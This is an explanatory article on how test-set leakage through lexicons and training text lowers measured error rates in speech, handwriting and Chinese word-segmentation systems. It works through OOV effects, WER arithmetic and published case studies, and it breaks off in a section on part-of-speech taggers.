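# Test-set leakage through lexicons and training text: how it changes measured error rates and how to report it

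## Lexicons, error rates and held-out tests

Automatic recognisers turn recorded speech, handwriting or images of print into text. Developers test them on material that people have already transcribed and count the mistakes. Test-set leakage occurs when a system receives information about the test material, before or during the test, that it would not have in use. This information can come through the lexicon, the list of words that a system may output or that it favours. If whoever compiled the list drew on the test transcripts, the error count can fall even though the system is no better at recognition. Leakage through the text from which the system learned is called contamination.

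### From signal to words

A speech recogniser cuts the sound into short overlapping slices, typically one every ten milliseconds. A neural network converts the slices into probabilities for letters, word fragments or phones (the sounds of a language, such as the p in "pad"). Many handwriting recognisers do much the same with narrow strips of an image. Several letter sequences often fit the signal about equally well, so a search compares the candidates and returns the one with the best total score.

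The lexicon limits which words the search can consider. In a conventional speech recogniser, it is a pronunciation dictionary, where the entry for "speech" lists the phones s, p, iy, ch. A word without an entry can never appear in the output, as Zhang (2019) explains in *Strategies for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Words in Automatic Speech Recognition*. Networks that output letters or word fragments don't need a dictionary, but developers can still restrict the output to one. The search then follows a tree of listed spellings and drops a candidate as soon as its letters no longer match the start of any listed word. Softer lexicons raise the scores of listed words but still allow others.

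EAGLES's *Vocabulary* (1997), part of a handbook from a European standards group for language technology, describes an out-of-vocabulary (OOV) word as one that appears in the evaluation test but not in the lexicon, the set of words the recogniser can output. Whether a word is OOV therefore depends on both the lexicon and the test, and anyone who edits the lexicon with the test in view can reduce the number of OOV words to zero. OOV words also tend to cause errors in the words around them. In an example from Zhang, the recogniser had no entry for the company name AIRCOA and turned "known as AIRCOA" into "known a circle", so one missing word produced two errors.

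The language model assigns probabilities to word sequences and steers the search towards likely text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, contrast "I will be back soonish" with "I will be bassoon dish": the two sound alike, and only the first is a plausible sentence. In the simplest arrangement the search adds the two kinds of evidence together:

score(text) = log P(text | signal) + λ · log P_LM(text)

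Here P(text | signal) is the network's probability for the text, P_LM(text) is the language model's, and λ is a weight that developers tune on separate data. Most systems also correct for length, because short texts otherwise score too well.

An encoder-decoder speech recogniser with no lexicon and no added language model may still favour sentences that occurred in its training text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the same textbook's chapter on speech recognition, explain that such a network chooses each letter in view of the letters it has already output, and learns an implicit language model from its training transcripts. Another common design, the CTC (connectionist temporal classification) network, chooses its output for each slice independently, given the sound, and learns no such model.

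### Word error rate and related measures

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program aligns the system's output with the reference transcript using as few edits as possible, and counts them:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the reference. Suppose a speaker says "we met Aird at the old mill" and the system returns "we met a bird at the mill". The system has substituted "a" for "Aird", inserted "bird" and deleted "old". Three errors over seven reference words give a WER of 43%. If the surname had been in the lexicon and the system had recognized it correctly, only the deletion would remain and the WER would be 14%, with the same recording and the same network.

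Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%. Developers usually normalise both texts before scoring, for instance by removing "uh" and "um" or by treating "I'm" and "I am" as equal. Figures computed under different normalisation rules are not strictly comparable. Every word counts equally, so a wrong surname adds no more to the WER than a wrong "the". A WER also means little unless the task is known. Jurafsky and Martin give rough figures from 2023–24 of 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks and 25.5% for dinner-party conversation. A drop of one percentage point would remove most of the remaining errors on the audiobooks but only about 4% of those on the conversation.

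Some other measures turn up in the same literature:

- Character error rate is the same fraction computed over characters, and is usual for Chinese.
- Exact-match accuracy is the share of items (word images, lines or utterances) whose output is identical to the reference.
- Precision is the share of the items a system returned that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the items it should have returned that it did return.
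- F-score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is low whenever either of them is low.

Coverage and in-lexicon precision describe the lexicon's contribution to a score. Coverage is the share of test words the lexicon contains. In-lexicon precision, despite its name, is accuracy on those words.

A lexicon can change the WER even when no test data has leaked. In *Supplementary Resources and Analysis for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Rossenbach, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) ran their networks without a lexicon, with a lexicon of 216,000 words, and with both that lexicon and a language model. The table gives the WER in per cent on their combined English test set. A transducer is a network with a built-in component that takes earlier output into account.

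| Network and amount of training speech | No lexicon | Lexicon | Lexicon and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, 250 hours | 18.6 | 17.3 | 13.8 |
| Transducer, 250 hours | 15.9 | 15.5 | 14.1 |
| CTC, 2,500 hours | 11.5 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| Transducer, 2,500 hours | 9.3 | 9.2 | 8.8 |

The weakest network, a CTC network with 250 hours of training data, gained the most. The lexicon lowered its error rate by 1.3 points and the language model lowered it by another 3.5, while the best transducer gained half a point from both together. Rossenbach and colleagues were surprised that the word list alone helped at all. The gains are legitimate, but they don't come only from the search. The word list came from the transcripts of 25,000 hours of speech, so the smaller systems also benefited from far more text than their own training data held.

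### What a held-out test estimates

Recognisers are needed for material that has no transcript yet, so the useful error rate is the one on new material. A test set is a sample that represents this material. Developers hold the sample out, meaning that they keep it away from everything they use to build the system. Jurafsky and Martin add that the sample should match the intended use, so a system for chemistry lectures should be tested on chemistry lectures. The WER then estimates accuracy on further recordings of that kind, but it is a poor guide to accuracy on other kinds of speech, such as hotel bookings.

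A test-set error rate becomes an unreliable estimate of the error rate on new text when the system has been fitted to the test items. The most obvious cause is contamination, where a language model has trained on the test sentences and so assigns them probabilities that are too high. Developers can also fit a system to the test set without copying any text, by running the test many times and keeping whichever changes help. The system gradually comes to fit that one sample, which is why Jurafsky and Martin recommend doing the repeated runs on a separate development set. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes leakage in general as a relationship in the data that would be absent from the population the claim is about. Its survey collected errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields, and every field had cases of leakage.

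If a test of 10,000 words contains 100 that are missing from the lexicon, the next 10,000 words of similar material will probably also contain about 100 missing words, but mostly different ones, such as other surnames and village names. Adding the first 100 to the lexicon leaves the test with no unknown words, while new material still has nearly as many as before. The test score then no longer estimates the error rate on real material, in which speakers use words that the lexicon lacks.

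### Would the information be available in use?

A general dictionary also contains most of the test words, but using one is acceptable, unlike using the doctored list. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as bringing in information about the target "that should not be legitimately available", which leaves open what is legitimate. The workable test is whether the system would have the information when doing its job. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for research that relies on machine learning, describes a model for predicting hypertension that failed this test. One of its inputs was a feature that is not available when a clinician makes the prediction for a new patient, and this raised the model's apparent performance.

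A general dictionary is acceptable because it exists before the recording is made and will still be available for the next one. Rossenbach and colleagues used a lexicon of this type, built without looking at the test set. They took the words of a published pronunciation dictionary that occur in the training transcripts, and added every other word that occurs there at least four times. The date of a dictionary can matter, though. If the test consists of old news broadcasts and the dictionary is newer, it may list names that had only just become known when the broadcasts aired. A system transcribing tomorrow's news would have no such dictionary. *REFORMS* warns of the same problem in forecasting, where randomly splitting a time series puts future information into the training data.

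A phone's contact list also passes, if the stated use is dictation on that phone. The owner saved Aird's number before mentioning Aird, so the system may fairly favour the name. But the test has to use the full list, including the hundreds of people nobody mentions, because surplus entries can cause errors. Medallia's *Custom vocabulary*, the documentation of a commercial transcription service that lets customers supply their own words, warns that a poorly matched list may produce more false detections, because the software weights the custom words strongly. An experimenter who trims the contacts to the people named in the test recordings removes that risk by using knowledge the phone would not have.

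A test is not held out if the recogniser uses a word list extracted from the test transcripts. In actual use, there is no transcript to extract words from, because the system has to produce it. The same objection applies even if the list is unordered and the recogniser must still work out which word goes where.

Whether a lexicon counts as leakage depends on both the list and the claim it is used to support. A register of the surnames in one parish is leakage if the claim is about handwriting in general, but it is fair if the claim is about that parish's records and the archive had the register beforehand. DSSG's *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020) treats expert knowledge as a grey area, because builders want to use everything they know, but some of it may not hold for future data, and the system then performs worse than expected in service. A specialist who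 adds likely names to a lexicon after years of reading the test documents is a similar case.

### Three meanings of "closed"

The word "closed" is especially confusing here because it has three meanings, none of which implies another. A closed-vocabulary recogniser can output only words on its list. In a closed-vocabulary test, every word is on the list. In the closed track of a contest, entrants may not use outside data.

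The systems of Rossenbach and colleagues had a closed vocabulary whenever the lexicon was on, yet 0.47% of the words in their test were not in it. When they cut the lexicon back to the published dictionary alone, the share rose to 1.85%. The reported WER therefore includes errors on unknown words, as it should. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *OOV Modelling* describes a telephone weather service whose recogniser had a vocabulary of 2,009 words. Only 2.2% of the words in the test were OOV, but they were spread over 314 of the 2,029 utterances, or 15.5%. Scoring only the other 1,715 utterances would give a closed-vocabulary result. Braun, Madikeri and Motlicek (2021), in *A Comparison of Methods for OOV-Word Recognition on a New Public Dataset*, deliberately built test sets with a high proportion of OOV words to compare methods for recognising them.

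*N-gram Language Models*, an earlier draft of the Jurafsky and Martin chapter on language models, uses "closed vocabulary" in more than one sense. It defines a closed vocabulary system as one where the test set can only contain words from the known lexicon, which is a condition on the test, though the phrase describes the system. It also counts models that work with word fragments as closed, because they can spell any word from known pieces and so have no unknown words. Rossenbach and colleagues call a network that outputs fragments without a lexicon open, because it can produce any word. Both usages are defensible, but they give opposite labels to the same ability.

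The same draft also warns against building a language model with any prior knowledge of the test set's vocabulary. For a system that works with whole words, this is hard to reconcile with a closed-vocabulary test, in which every test word must be on the system's word list. Unless the task itself has a fixed vocabulary, as spoken digit recognition does, the only way to guarantee full coverage is to check the test set against the list, then add the missing words or discard the test items that contain them.

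A reader who sees "closed-vocabulary WER: 6%" may expect an error rate of about 6% on a new box of letters. If the phrase meant that every word in the test was in the lexicon, the figure leaves out the errors that unlisted names would have caused, and the error rate on the letters will be higher. "Closed track" also misleads, because it sounds strict. A closed track bans outside data to keep results comparable, and Rossenbach and colleagues say comparability suffers when researchers use whatever data they like. The ban may well rule out an ordinary dictionary, but it does not by itself stop an entrant from taking a word list from the organisers' own corpus, including the test portion.

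## How test words in a lexicon lower the error rate

A word list taken from the test transcripts can remove errors in three ways. It lets the recogniser output words that it otherwise couldn't. It also helps prevent errors in the adjacent words, which the recogniser often gets wrong when it can't output the right word. And if the list contains only test words, the recogniser has fewer wrong words to choose from.

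### What the search does with a missing word

The sentence "we met Aird at the old mill" could also be a line in a handwritten letter. The search follows several candidates at once through the tree of listed spellings and returns the complete word with the best score.

Suppose the network reads a surname correctly, giving "Aird" a probability of 0.6 and "Bird" 0.2, and spreads the rest over other strings. The lexicon has "air" and "airy" but not "Aird", so the search follows a, i and r, finds no branch for d, and drops "Aird". It returns "Bird" instead, an error caused by the lexicon. Adding "Aird" to the lexicon corrects the error.

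In running text, a word missing from the lexicon can also cause errors in nearby words that are in the lexicon. Hetherington (1995), in *A Characterization of the Problem of New, Out-of-Vocabulary Words in Continuous-Speech Recognition*, reports an air-travel system that lacked the word "Chicago" and turned "arrive in Chicago around seven" into "arrive in do you have no around seven". The search must match the whole stretch of sound to listed words. If the words it picks are longer or shorter than the true one, the boundary with the next word shifts, and the next word is matched to the wrong stretch of sound. The language model then scores that next word using the wrong preceding word. Adding the missing word to the lexicon can therefore correct these errors too.

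Now suppose the ink has smudged, and the network gives "Bird" 0.4 and "Aird" 0.35. A dictionary that contains both words returns "Bird". A list of only the words in the letter has no "Bird", so the search returns the correct reading, "Aird", even though the network scored it lower. Adding forty test words to a large dictionary does not do this. The effect requires replacing the dictionary with the test's own vocabulary, as in the test-word dictionary of a word-segmentation contest. A separate short list for each image narrows the choices further.

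Xue and Govindaraju, in *On the Dependence of Handwritten Word Recognizers on Lexicons*, worked out how much competitors should matter. They treat recognition as a tournament in which the right word meets the other entries one by one. A newcomer gets to challenge the right word only if it scores better than every wrong word already beaten, and for the nth word on the list the chance of that is 1/(n − 1). The expected number of challenges is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which grows roughly like the natural logarithm of n. If the right word loses a single challenge with probability r, then approximately

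accuracy ≈ e^(−r · ln n), with r = q^D

Here q is the probability that the recogniser overlooks a one-letter difference, and D is the average number of letter edits that separate two entries. With an illustrative value of r = 0.01, accuracy is 90.2% for a lexicon of 30,000 words and 93.5% for one of 800. Similar entries make D small and r large, so ten look-alike words can be harder to recognise than ten dissimilar ones.

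Xue and Govindaraju added two fitted parameters to this formula and checked it on images of US postal words with five recognisers. For lists of 5 to 40 words, the predictions were off by little more than one percentage point. For lists of 100 and 1,000 words, they were off by more, though by less than 4.5 points on average, so the formula is only a rough guide for a full dictionary. Their lists always contained the right word, so accuracy fell with list size only because more wrong words competed with it.

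### Coverage times in-lexicon precision

When every test item is a single word, a simple identity separates what the lexicon contributes from what the recogniser contributes. Let the test have N word images, of which n show a word that is in the lexicon, and let the recogniser get k images right. It can output only listed words, so all k correct answers fall among the n. Hence

k/N = (n/N) × (k/n)

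accuracy = coverage × in-lexicon precision

If a recogniser can output only words in its lexicon, its accuracy cannot exceed the lexicon's coverage of the test set. With 91% coverage, even a recogniser that reads handwriting perfectly gets at most 91% of the test words right. Coverage depends only on the word list and the test labels.

Precision usually falls as the lexicon grows, because every added word is a possible wrong answer for the words already covered. Enlarging the lexicon lowers the error rate only if coverage grows by a larger factor than precision shrinks. A compiler who hasn't seen the test labels doesn't know which words the test will use, and so has to add many useless words to catch a few useful ones. A compiler who has the labels can add only words that occur in the test, and loses almost no precision.

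In running text, the same identity holds for the share of reference words recognized correctly, but not for the WER, which also counts insertions. The two factors are also no longer independent, because a word missing from the lexicon lowers the accuracy on the listed words around it.

### Lexicons for Manchu documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Governs Accuracy*, measured both factors in optical character recognition (OCR) of Manchu, a language of the Qing dynasty's archives. Their study is not a case of leakage, because they built the added words from training transcriptions, ranked them by training frequency, and used a separate validation set to choose how many to add. They do disclose earlier exploratory experiments on the test set. The arithmetic would be the same for leaked words, and the study includes all the numbers needed for it.

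Manchu forms words by attaching suffixes to a stem. The stem *ara-*, "write", gives *araha*, "wrote", and *arahangge*, "that which was written". Yu and colleagues trained their recogniser on 55,240 images of single words and tested it on 5,389 images of 792 different words, almost none of which occur in the training set. Their base dictionary had 29,024 entries. To extend it, they split the training words into 2,879 roots and 181 chains of suffixes and joined every root to every chain, which gave about 510,000 candidates. Most of these are probably rare or nonexistent, since only 1.08% appear in an outside Manchu corpus.

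The results in the table are percentages averaged over three training runs. The middle columns cover 336 test words whose root occurs in the training data but whose exact form does not. Each word counts once, however many images show it. Precision is accuracy divided by coverage. The last column is computed over all 5,389 images.

| Lexicon | Coverage, known roots | In-lexicon precision, known roots | Accuracy, known roots | Accuracy, all images |
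|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 68.5 | 92.8 | 63.6 | 82.4 |
| Dictionary and best 250,000 candidates | 97.0 | 89.0 | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Dictionary and all 510,000 candidates | 97.6 | 88.0 | 85.9 | 81.5 |

On the known roots, adding the first 250,000 candidates raised coverage by more than 40% of its original value and lowered precision by only about 4%. The remaining 260,000 added almost no coverage and lowered precision by another point. Over all images the gain was smaller, because the dictionary already covered 90.9% of them. The best 250,000 candidates raised that to 94.6%, while precision fell from 90.6% to 89.0%.

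Words with an unfamiliar root show the effect of competition almost in isolation, because the added candidates could supply few new correct answers. The dictionary already covered 97.6% of the images of these words, and the candidates were all built from familiar roots. Accuracy on these images fell from 88.0% with the dictionary alone to 86.8% with 250,000 candidates added and 81.5% with all the candidates added.

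The best result came from enforcing the lexicon only some of the time. Yu and colleagues decoded each image twice, once with the lexicon and once freely, letter by letter. If the best listed word scored much worse than the free reading, the system returned the free reading. This fallback reached 85.5% on all images with the small lexicon. With the 250,000 candidates added, it reached only 82.6%, partly because it more often returned the free reading for words that were in the lexicon.

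Adding only the missing test words to the dictionary instead would have raised coverage to 100%. The list would hardly have grown, because the whole test has only 792 different words. If the recogniser read the new entries as well as the old ones, accuracy would be close to 91%, higher than with either half a million candidates or the fallback, and with no change to the recogniser. This is an estimate from the study's figures, not a condition that Yu and colleagues ran. They did run a related oracle condition on an earlier model, which used knowledge of whether the correct word was in the dictionary to choose between the constrained and the free reading of each image. This raised accuracy by 2.3 points, from 86.0% to 88.3%.

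### How many errors one missing word causes

In connected speech, an OOV word causes more than one error on average. Schwartz, Nguyen and colleagues worked with people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. In *On Using Written Language Training Data for Spoken Language Modeling*, they give a rule of thumb that the word error rate goes up by 1.5 to 2 times the number of OOV words. They often saw errors in one or two adjacent words as well.

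Hetherington's estimate comes from running an air-travel recogniser with its full vocabulary of 2,461 words, and again with 1,135 of them removed and everything else the same. The removed words were mostly names of cities, airports, states and airlines. In 198 requests that each contained exactly one removed word, errors on those words rose from 18 to 260, and errors on all other words rose from 118 to 174. Each removed word therefore added an average of 1.22 errors on that word and 0.28 on other words, or 1.5 in total. The figure for other words is somewhat low, because his scoring attributed errors to the removed word wherever the alignment allowed it. Hetherington's *New words* (1995), a conference paper on these experiments, gives the same total.

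Most of the extra errors were near the missing words. The error rate rose from 6.5% to 23.3% on words next to a missing word, and from 6.1% to 38.8% on words between two missing words. Many of the words in between were "to", in requests such as "Milwaukee to Chicago", and the recogniser absorbed it into whatever it put in place of the cities. The recogniser replaced 45% of the missing words with another word of the same kind, such as Oakland for Cleveland. Those errors leave the rest of the sentence intact, and nobody reading the transcript would notice them.

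In *OOV Recovery with Efficient 2nd Pass Decoding and Open-Vocabulary Word-Level RNNLM Rescoring*, Zhang, Povey and Khudanpur removed 45,000 infrequent words from a 91,000-word Spanish lexicon, which left 20.6% of the test words out of vocabulary. For native speakers, the WER was 29.7% with the reduced lexicon and 5.9% with the full one. The difference of 23.8 points gives a third figure of about 1.2 extra errors per missing word. A lower figure is plausible here because, when about one word in five is missing, the errors that missing words cause in their neighbours overlap.

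Adding a missing word to the lexicon prevents only some of the errors that its absence caused, because the word is rare or absent in the language model's training text and so gets a low probability. When Schwartz and colleagues enlarged their lexicon from about 20,000 words to 40,000, the recogniser got only 50% to 70% of the newly listed words right. The share of OOV words fell by 2.1 points, and they estimated that this lowered WER by 1 to 1.5 points. Their overall WER fell further, from 16.4% to 12.9%, but they had also added three years of newspaper text to the language model's training data.

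Hetherington had more success with new entries. A system with no training on the new words had only 1.6 times the error rate of a fully trained system on those words. His language model treated city names as a class, which probably helped, since it could apply the statistics of other cities to a new one.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a test has 1,000 words, 40 of which are missing from the recogniser's dictionary. Each missing word causes 1.6 errors on average, including errors in neighbouring words, and the recogniser has an 8% error rate on the other 960 words. If the dictionary contains only the words in the test, the error rate on listed words drops to 5% because most of the words they could be confused with are gone.

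| Lexicon | Errors due to the 40 words | Errors on the other 960 | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dictionary | 64 | 76.8 | 14.1% |
| The same dictionary plus the 40 words | 3.2 | 76.8 | 8.0% |
| Test words only | 2 | 48 | 5.0% |

The WER falls by 9.1 points in total. Making the 40 words reachable accounts for 3.7 points, since they were certain to cause 40 errors before and now cause 3.2. Another 2.4 points come from eliminating the 24 further errors that the missing words had caused around them. The last 3 points come from removing competitors.

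Given what Schwartz and colleagues found, 8% is an optimistic error rate for words that are missing from the language model's training text. If half of the 40 added words were still misrecognized, at one error each, the WER would be 9.7% instead of 8.0%, which is still about a third below the WER without leakage.

The reduction in error rate does not carry over to the next document, where the enlarged dictionary would again have an error rate of about 14%. The list of test words would do far worse than the ordinary dictionary because it lacks the common words that the first document didn't use.

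### What makes the effect larger or smaller

How much the WER falls depends on the share of OOV words in the test set. Zhang and colleagues also worked with LibriSpeech, a set of English audiobook recordings, where a lexicon of 200,000 words left only 0.4% to 0.5% of the test words uncovered. When they added exactly those missing words, in a condition labelled as an oracle, the WER fell from 2.84% to 2.56% on the clear recordings and from 7.38% to 7.18% on the harder ones. These drops are tiny in percentage points compared with the Spanish result, but the drop on the clear recordings is still about a tenth of all errors, and published systems often differ by less than that.

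Enlarging a lexicon without consulting the test set also lowers the error rate when it adds missing test words. In *Word-Level Speech Recognition with a Letter to Word Encoder*, Collobert, Hannun and Synnaeve (2020) built a recogniser that outputs whole words but accepts a new lexicon after training, because it computes its representation of each word from the letters. Trained on 100 hours of speech, it started with the 34,000 words in its transcripts and improved as they added frequent words from a large text collection. A version trained on 960 hours started with 89,000 words. Few test words were missing from that list, and extending it to 200,000 words left the WER almost unchanged.

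A lexicon of only the test words probably lowers the error rate most for weak recognisers, while adding the missing words to a full dictionary removes a larger share of a strong recogniser's errors. Yu and colleagues trained the same network on a quarter, a half and all of their images. Adding 250,000 candidates lowered in-lexicon precision by 6.5 points for the weakest version and only 3.9 for the strongest. A strong recogniser is better at rejecting wrong words, so it gains less when a short list removes them. It gains more, however, when a missing word is added to the list. In the LibriSpeech oracle run, the recogniser got about half of the added words right on the clear recordings and roughly a third on the harder ones.

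A good language model also reduces the effect of competing words. Schwartz and colleagues took test sentences in which every word belonged to a 5,000-word vocabulary and ran them with a vocabulary of 20,000. They had expected a large loss, but the WER rose only from 8.7% to 9.3%. Their explanation is that the extra words were all rarer than the original ones, so the language model rarely ranked them first. Cutting the vocabulary back to the original 5,000 words would therefore have lowered the WER by only 0.6 points. The Manchu recogniser had no word-level language model to reduce the effect of competing words. Yu and colleagues tried mildly favouring frequent candidates, but this did not undo the loss.

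The way a language forms words determines how many of them a dictionary built without the test set will miss. Suhm and colleagues, cited by Hetherington, analyzed more than 1,000 new words in English newspaper text and found that 45% were inflections of words already listed, 27% were names, and 6% were compounds of listed words. In Manchu, where a word can take several suffixes, the dictionary lacked 31.5% of the test words with a known root. In such a language, leaked test words fill many more gaps in the dictionary, unless it already generates those forms by rule.

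### Systems that can output any word

A recogniser that outputs letters or word fragments without a lexicon only has to get the sequence of fragments right, as *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out. Its coverage is therefore 100% by definition, and the identity does not help explain its error rate.

These systems can output words absent from their training data, but they often fail to recognize them. *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) gives two reasons. The network's implicit language model gives unfamiliar names a low probability, and names often break the spelling rules that the network has learned. A list that includes such a word can make the system more likely to output it by raising its score.

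Context biasing gives a speech model a list of words at the time of use, without retraining the network. *OWSM-Biasing* (2025) applied it to an open speech model of the same type as OpenAI's Whisper. Without a list, the model had difficulty recognizing words that occur fewer than 100 times in its training data, especially those that occur fewer than 50 times. With a list of 100 words, its error rate on rare words fell, even for words that never occur in the training data. A list taken from the test transcripts can therefore lower the error rate of an open-vocabulary system too. Such a system benefits less than a closed-lexicon system from the removal of competing words, because biasing still allows unlisted words.

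A leaked list of names could make a system look much better at recognizing names while changing the overall WER by only a few tenths of a point. *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) notes that rare words are often the most informative in a sentence, and that errors on them have little effect on the total because there are so few of them.

Collobert and colleagues directly compared a whole-word system with one that outputs word fragments. The two performed about equally when the whole-word system used only its training vocabulary. As its lexicon grew, the whole-word system performed better, and it was better at words that were in neither system's training data. The fragment system could spell those words, but less reliably.

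### Leaving missing words out

The WER can also fall when words missing from the vocabulary are left out of the output or the scoring. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones (2025), in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, encountered this problem while decoding text from magnetic recordings of the brain, mainly those of a person listening to Sherlock Holmes audiobooks. For each word the person hears, the system picks the best match from a small fixed vocabulary. The 50 most frequent words cover 48% of the text, 250 words cover 68% and 1,000 words cover 82%, but a larger vocabulary makes the system less accurate, even on the 50 most frequent words. With 250 words, nearly a third of the text is out of vocabulary, and researchers have to decide how to handle those positions.

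One option is to output nothing in place of a missing word. Jayalath and colleagues use a toy example to show why this distorts the score. The true text is "the best of the best", and the system produces "best in", then a gap for a missing word, then "town the". With a placeholder in the gap, turning the output into the true text takes at least five edits, a WER of 100%. Without the placeholder, the output is "best in town the", and four edits are enough, a WER of 80%. Both "best" and "the" can now line up with words in the true text, although the system has recognised nothing more than before. Such chance matches are most likely when the output is mostly wrong, and the study's error rates are around 90%.

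Their remedy is to insert the placeholder wherever no other method fills the gap. They also fill the gaps with random words as a baseline, to test whether a method for guessing missing words beats chance. In most of their runs, though, the system took the positions of missing words from annotations, which a user would not have. They repeated one method with a detector that estimated the positions from the system's uncertainty. The WER was 91% either way, so this particular test information made little difference.

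An ordinary recogniser can benefit more directly from omitting a word that is missing from its lexicon. The omission counts as one deletion, but replacing the word with listed words can count as four errors, as when the system outputs "do you have no" for "Chicago".

Evaluators can get the same improvement by changing the scoring instead of the lexicon. In the invented test of 1,000 words, suppose they exclude the 40 OOV words and all the errors these words caused. The remaining 960 words have 76.8 errors, a WER of 8.0%, which is the same as with the leaked dictionary. If they exclude only the 40 words and still count the errors they caused in neighbouring words, the WER is 10.5%.

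Filtering the test material before it is recorded has a similar effect and is harder to spot. Hetherington criticises the official American speech tests of the early 1990s for this. One *Wall Street Journal* condition had a vocabulary of 5,000 words and no OOV words. In the 20,000-word condition, the organisers kept only sentences whose words were all among the 64,000 most frequent. Schwartz and colleagues explain that this removed many misspellings and let programs store each word in two bytes. It also removed most of the rare words that a larger lexicon would have missed. With a lexicon of about 40,000 words, only 0.17% of the words in their development test were OOV, whereas Hetherington estimates 1.1% for unfiltered text. At his figure of 1.5 errors per missing word, the filter lowered the WER of such a system by about 1.4 points. Schwartz and colleagues measured that WER at 12.9%.

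## Lexicons compiled from the whole test corpus

The simplest way to leak vocabulary is to build one word list from the entire test corpus and use it for every item. Most researchers who have done this said so, because they wanted an upper limit or a test without unknown words. The gain has ranged from about a point to the removal of more than 90% of errors.

### Dividing Chinese text into words

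Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that works with words must first decide where each one begins and ends. In *The First International Chinese Word Segmentation Bakeoff*, Sproat and Emerson (2003) report on a contest in this task with twelve participating groups and four corpora. For comparison, they also ran a very simple program of their own that uses maximum matching. Starting at the left, it takes the longest dictionary entry that matches the text, then continues from the end of that entry. If no entry matches, it treats the next character as a word.

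This goes wrong, for example, when the text is "the men dine" written without spaces and the dictionary contains "the", "men", "dine" and "theme". The program takes "theme" because it is longer than "the", finds no word starting with the next letter, "n", leaves that letter as a word of its own, and finishes with "dine". Without "theme" in the dictionary, it would have found "the", "men" and "dine".

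Sproat and Emerson ran the program twice on each corpus, using a dictionary of only the training text's words for the baseline and only the test text's words for the topline. They called the topline a "cheating" experiment, since nobody could reasonably know exactly which words a test will contain. The table gives F-scores, where a word counts as found only if both boundaries are right. The OOV column gives the share of test words that do not occur in the training text.

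| Corpus | Training words | OOV | Training-word dictionary | Best closed-track system | Test-word dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia Sinica | 5.8 million | 2.2% | 0.915 | 0.961 | 0.992 |
| Beijing University | 1.1 million | 6.9% | 0.867 | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| City University of Hong Kong | 240,000 | 7.1% | 0.867 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Penn Chinese Treebank | 250,000 | 18.1% | 0.725 | 0.881 | 0.985 |

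When given the test's own words, this crude program outscored every contestant on every corpus. On the Treebank, the best score was 0.881 in the closed track and 0.912 in the open track, where entrants could add outside dictionaries and other text. On the other three corpora, no entry in either track scored above 0.961.

Without the leaked dictionary, the best closed-track system covered about 60% of the distance from baseline to topline on three of the corpora, and 66% on the Beijing corpus. These systems fell short of the topline mostly because they missed OOV words. The closed-track systems that were best at finding OOV words found between 67% and 76% of them, depending on the corpus, while the simple program found at least 98.8% with the leaked dictionary.

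However, the OOV rate alone does not predict the gain. On the Treebank, the leaked dictionary raised recall by 18 points, and about 17 of those came from OOV words. On the Academia Sinica corpus, OOV words could contribute at most 2.2 points, yet recall rose by 7.3. The rest came from words already in the training dictionary. The program found 93.8% of these with that dictionary and 99.0% with the test's own. The Academia Sinica training text is by far the largest, so its dictionary probably has many entries like "theme" that happen to fit across a word boundary. A dictionary of test words contains few such entries, and most of the gain on this corpus comes from removing them.

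A test-word dictionary also reveals how the annotators divided the test text into words. Andi Wu, one of the contestants, noticed that the Treebank's annotators had consistently split the expression for "20th century" into two words in the training data but treated it as one word in the test data. A system that used only the training data could not have learned this. The test-word dictionary contains the one-word form, and maximum matching selects it because it is longer. Part of the topline score therefore reflects agreement with one set of annotators on one text.

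Sproat and Emerson noted that other publications had occasionally reported scores close to their topline, and advised readers to keep the contest in mind when they saw such scores. High scores can have causes other than leakage. Earlier contests within China, for example, had accepted more than one way of dividing some phrases. But an F-score of 0.98 on unseen text under strict scoring would have needed an explanation in 2003.

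Until then, researchers had often tested their systems on texts they chose themselves. The contest gave everyone the same test text three days before the results were due, and had open-track entrants explain how much each source contributed to their results. Models that label individual characters have since displaced dictionary matching, and current language models process Chinese without dividing it into words first.

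### Which tags a word may take

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. An unsupervised tagger learns from unlabelled text, using a lexicon that lists the tags each word may take, such as noun or verb for "play". In *Part of Speech Tagging in Context* (2004), Banko and Moore compared five such taggers on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which annotators had tagged every word. They trained on sections 0 to 18 and tested on sections 22 to 24. To avoid unknown words, they built the lexicon from the full Treebank, including the test sections. The lexicon therefore contained every test word and every tag the annotators had given it in those sections.

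Despite this help, the taggers got only 72% to 77% of the words right, where earlier publications had reported 87% to 96%. Banko and Moore traced the problem to rare tags. Four of the five taggers were hidden Markov models (HMMs), which treat the tags as an unseen sequence that generates the words. In the usual form,

P(words, tags) = ∏ P(tag | two previous tags) · P(word | tag)

where the product runs over all positions in the text. Training starts with all the permitted tags of a word on an equal footing, then repeatedly adjusts the probabilities so that the training text becomes more likely.

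A lexicon drawn from annotated text gives common words some tags that are almost never right. For example, annotators once tagged "The" as a verb by mistake, tagged every word of the title "The People Next Door" as a proper noun, and sometimes labelled "a" as a symbol. The lexicon doesn't record how rare these uses are, so the tagger starts by treating them as just as likely as the right ones.

Wang and Schuurmans report in *Improved Estimation for Unsupervised Part-of-Speech Tagging* that their HMM labelled every "a" as a list marker, the tag for the letters in a list numbered a, b, c. It used that tag 72 times as often as the annotators had. The ordinary training procedure does not prevent this because it only rewards making the text more probable, and the model can do that just as well by using the list-marker tag for articles as by using the article tag.

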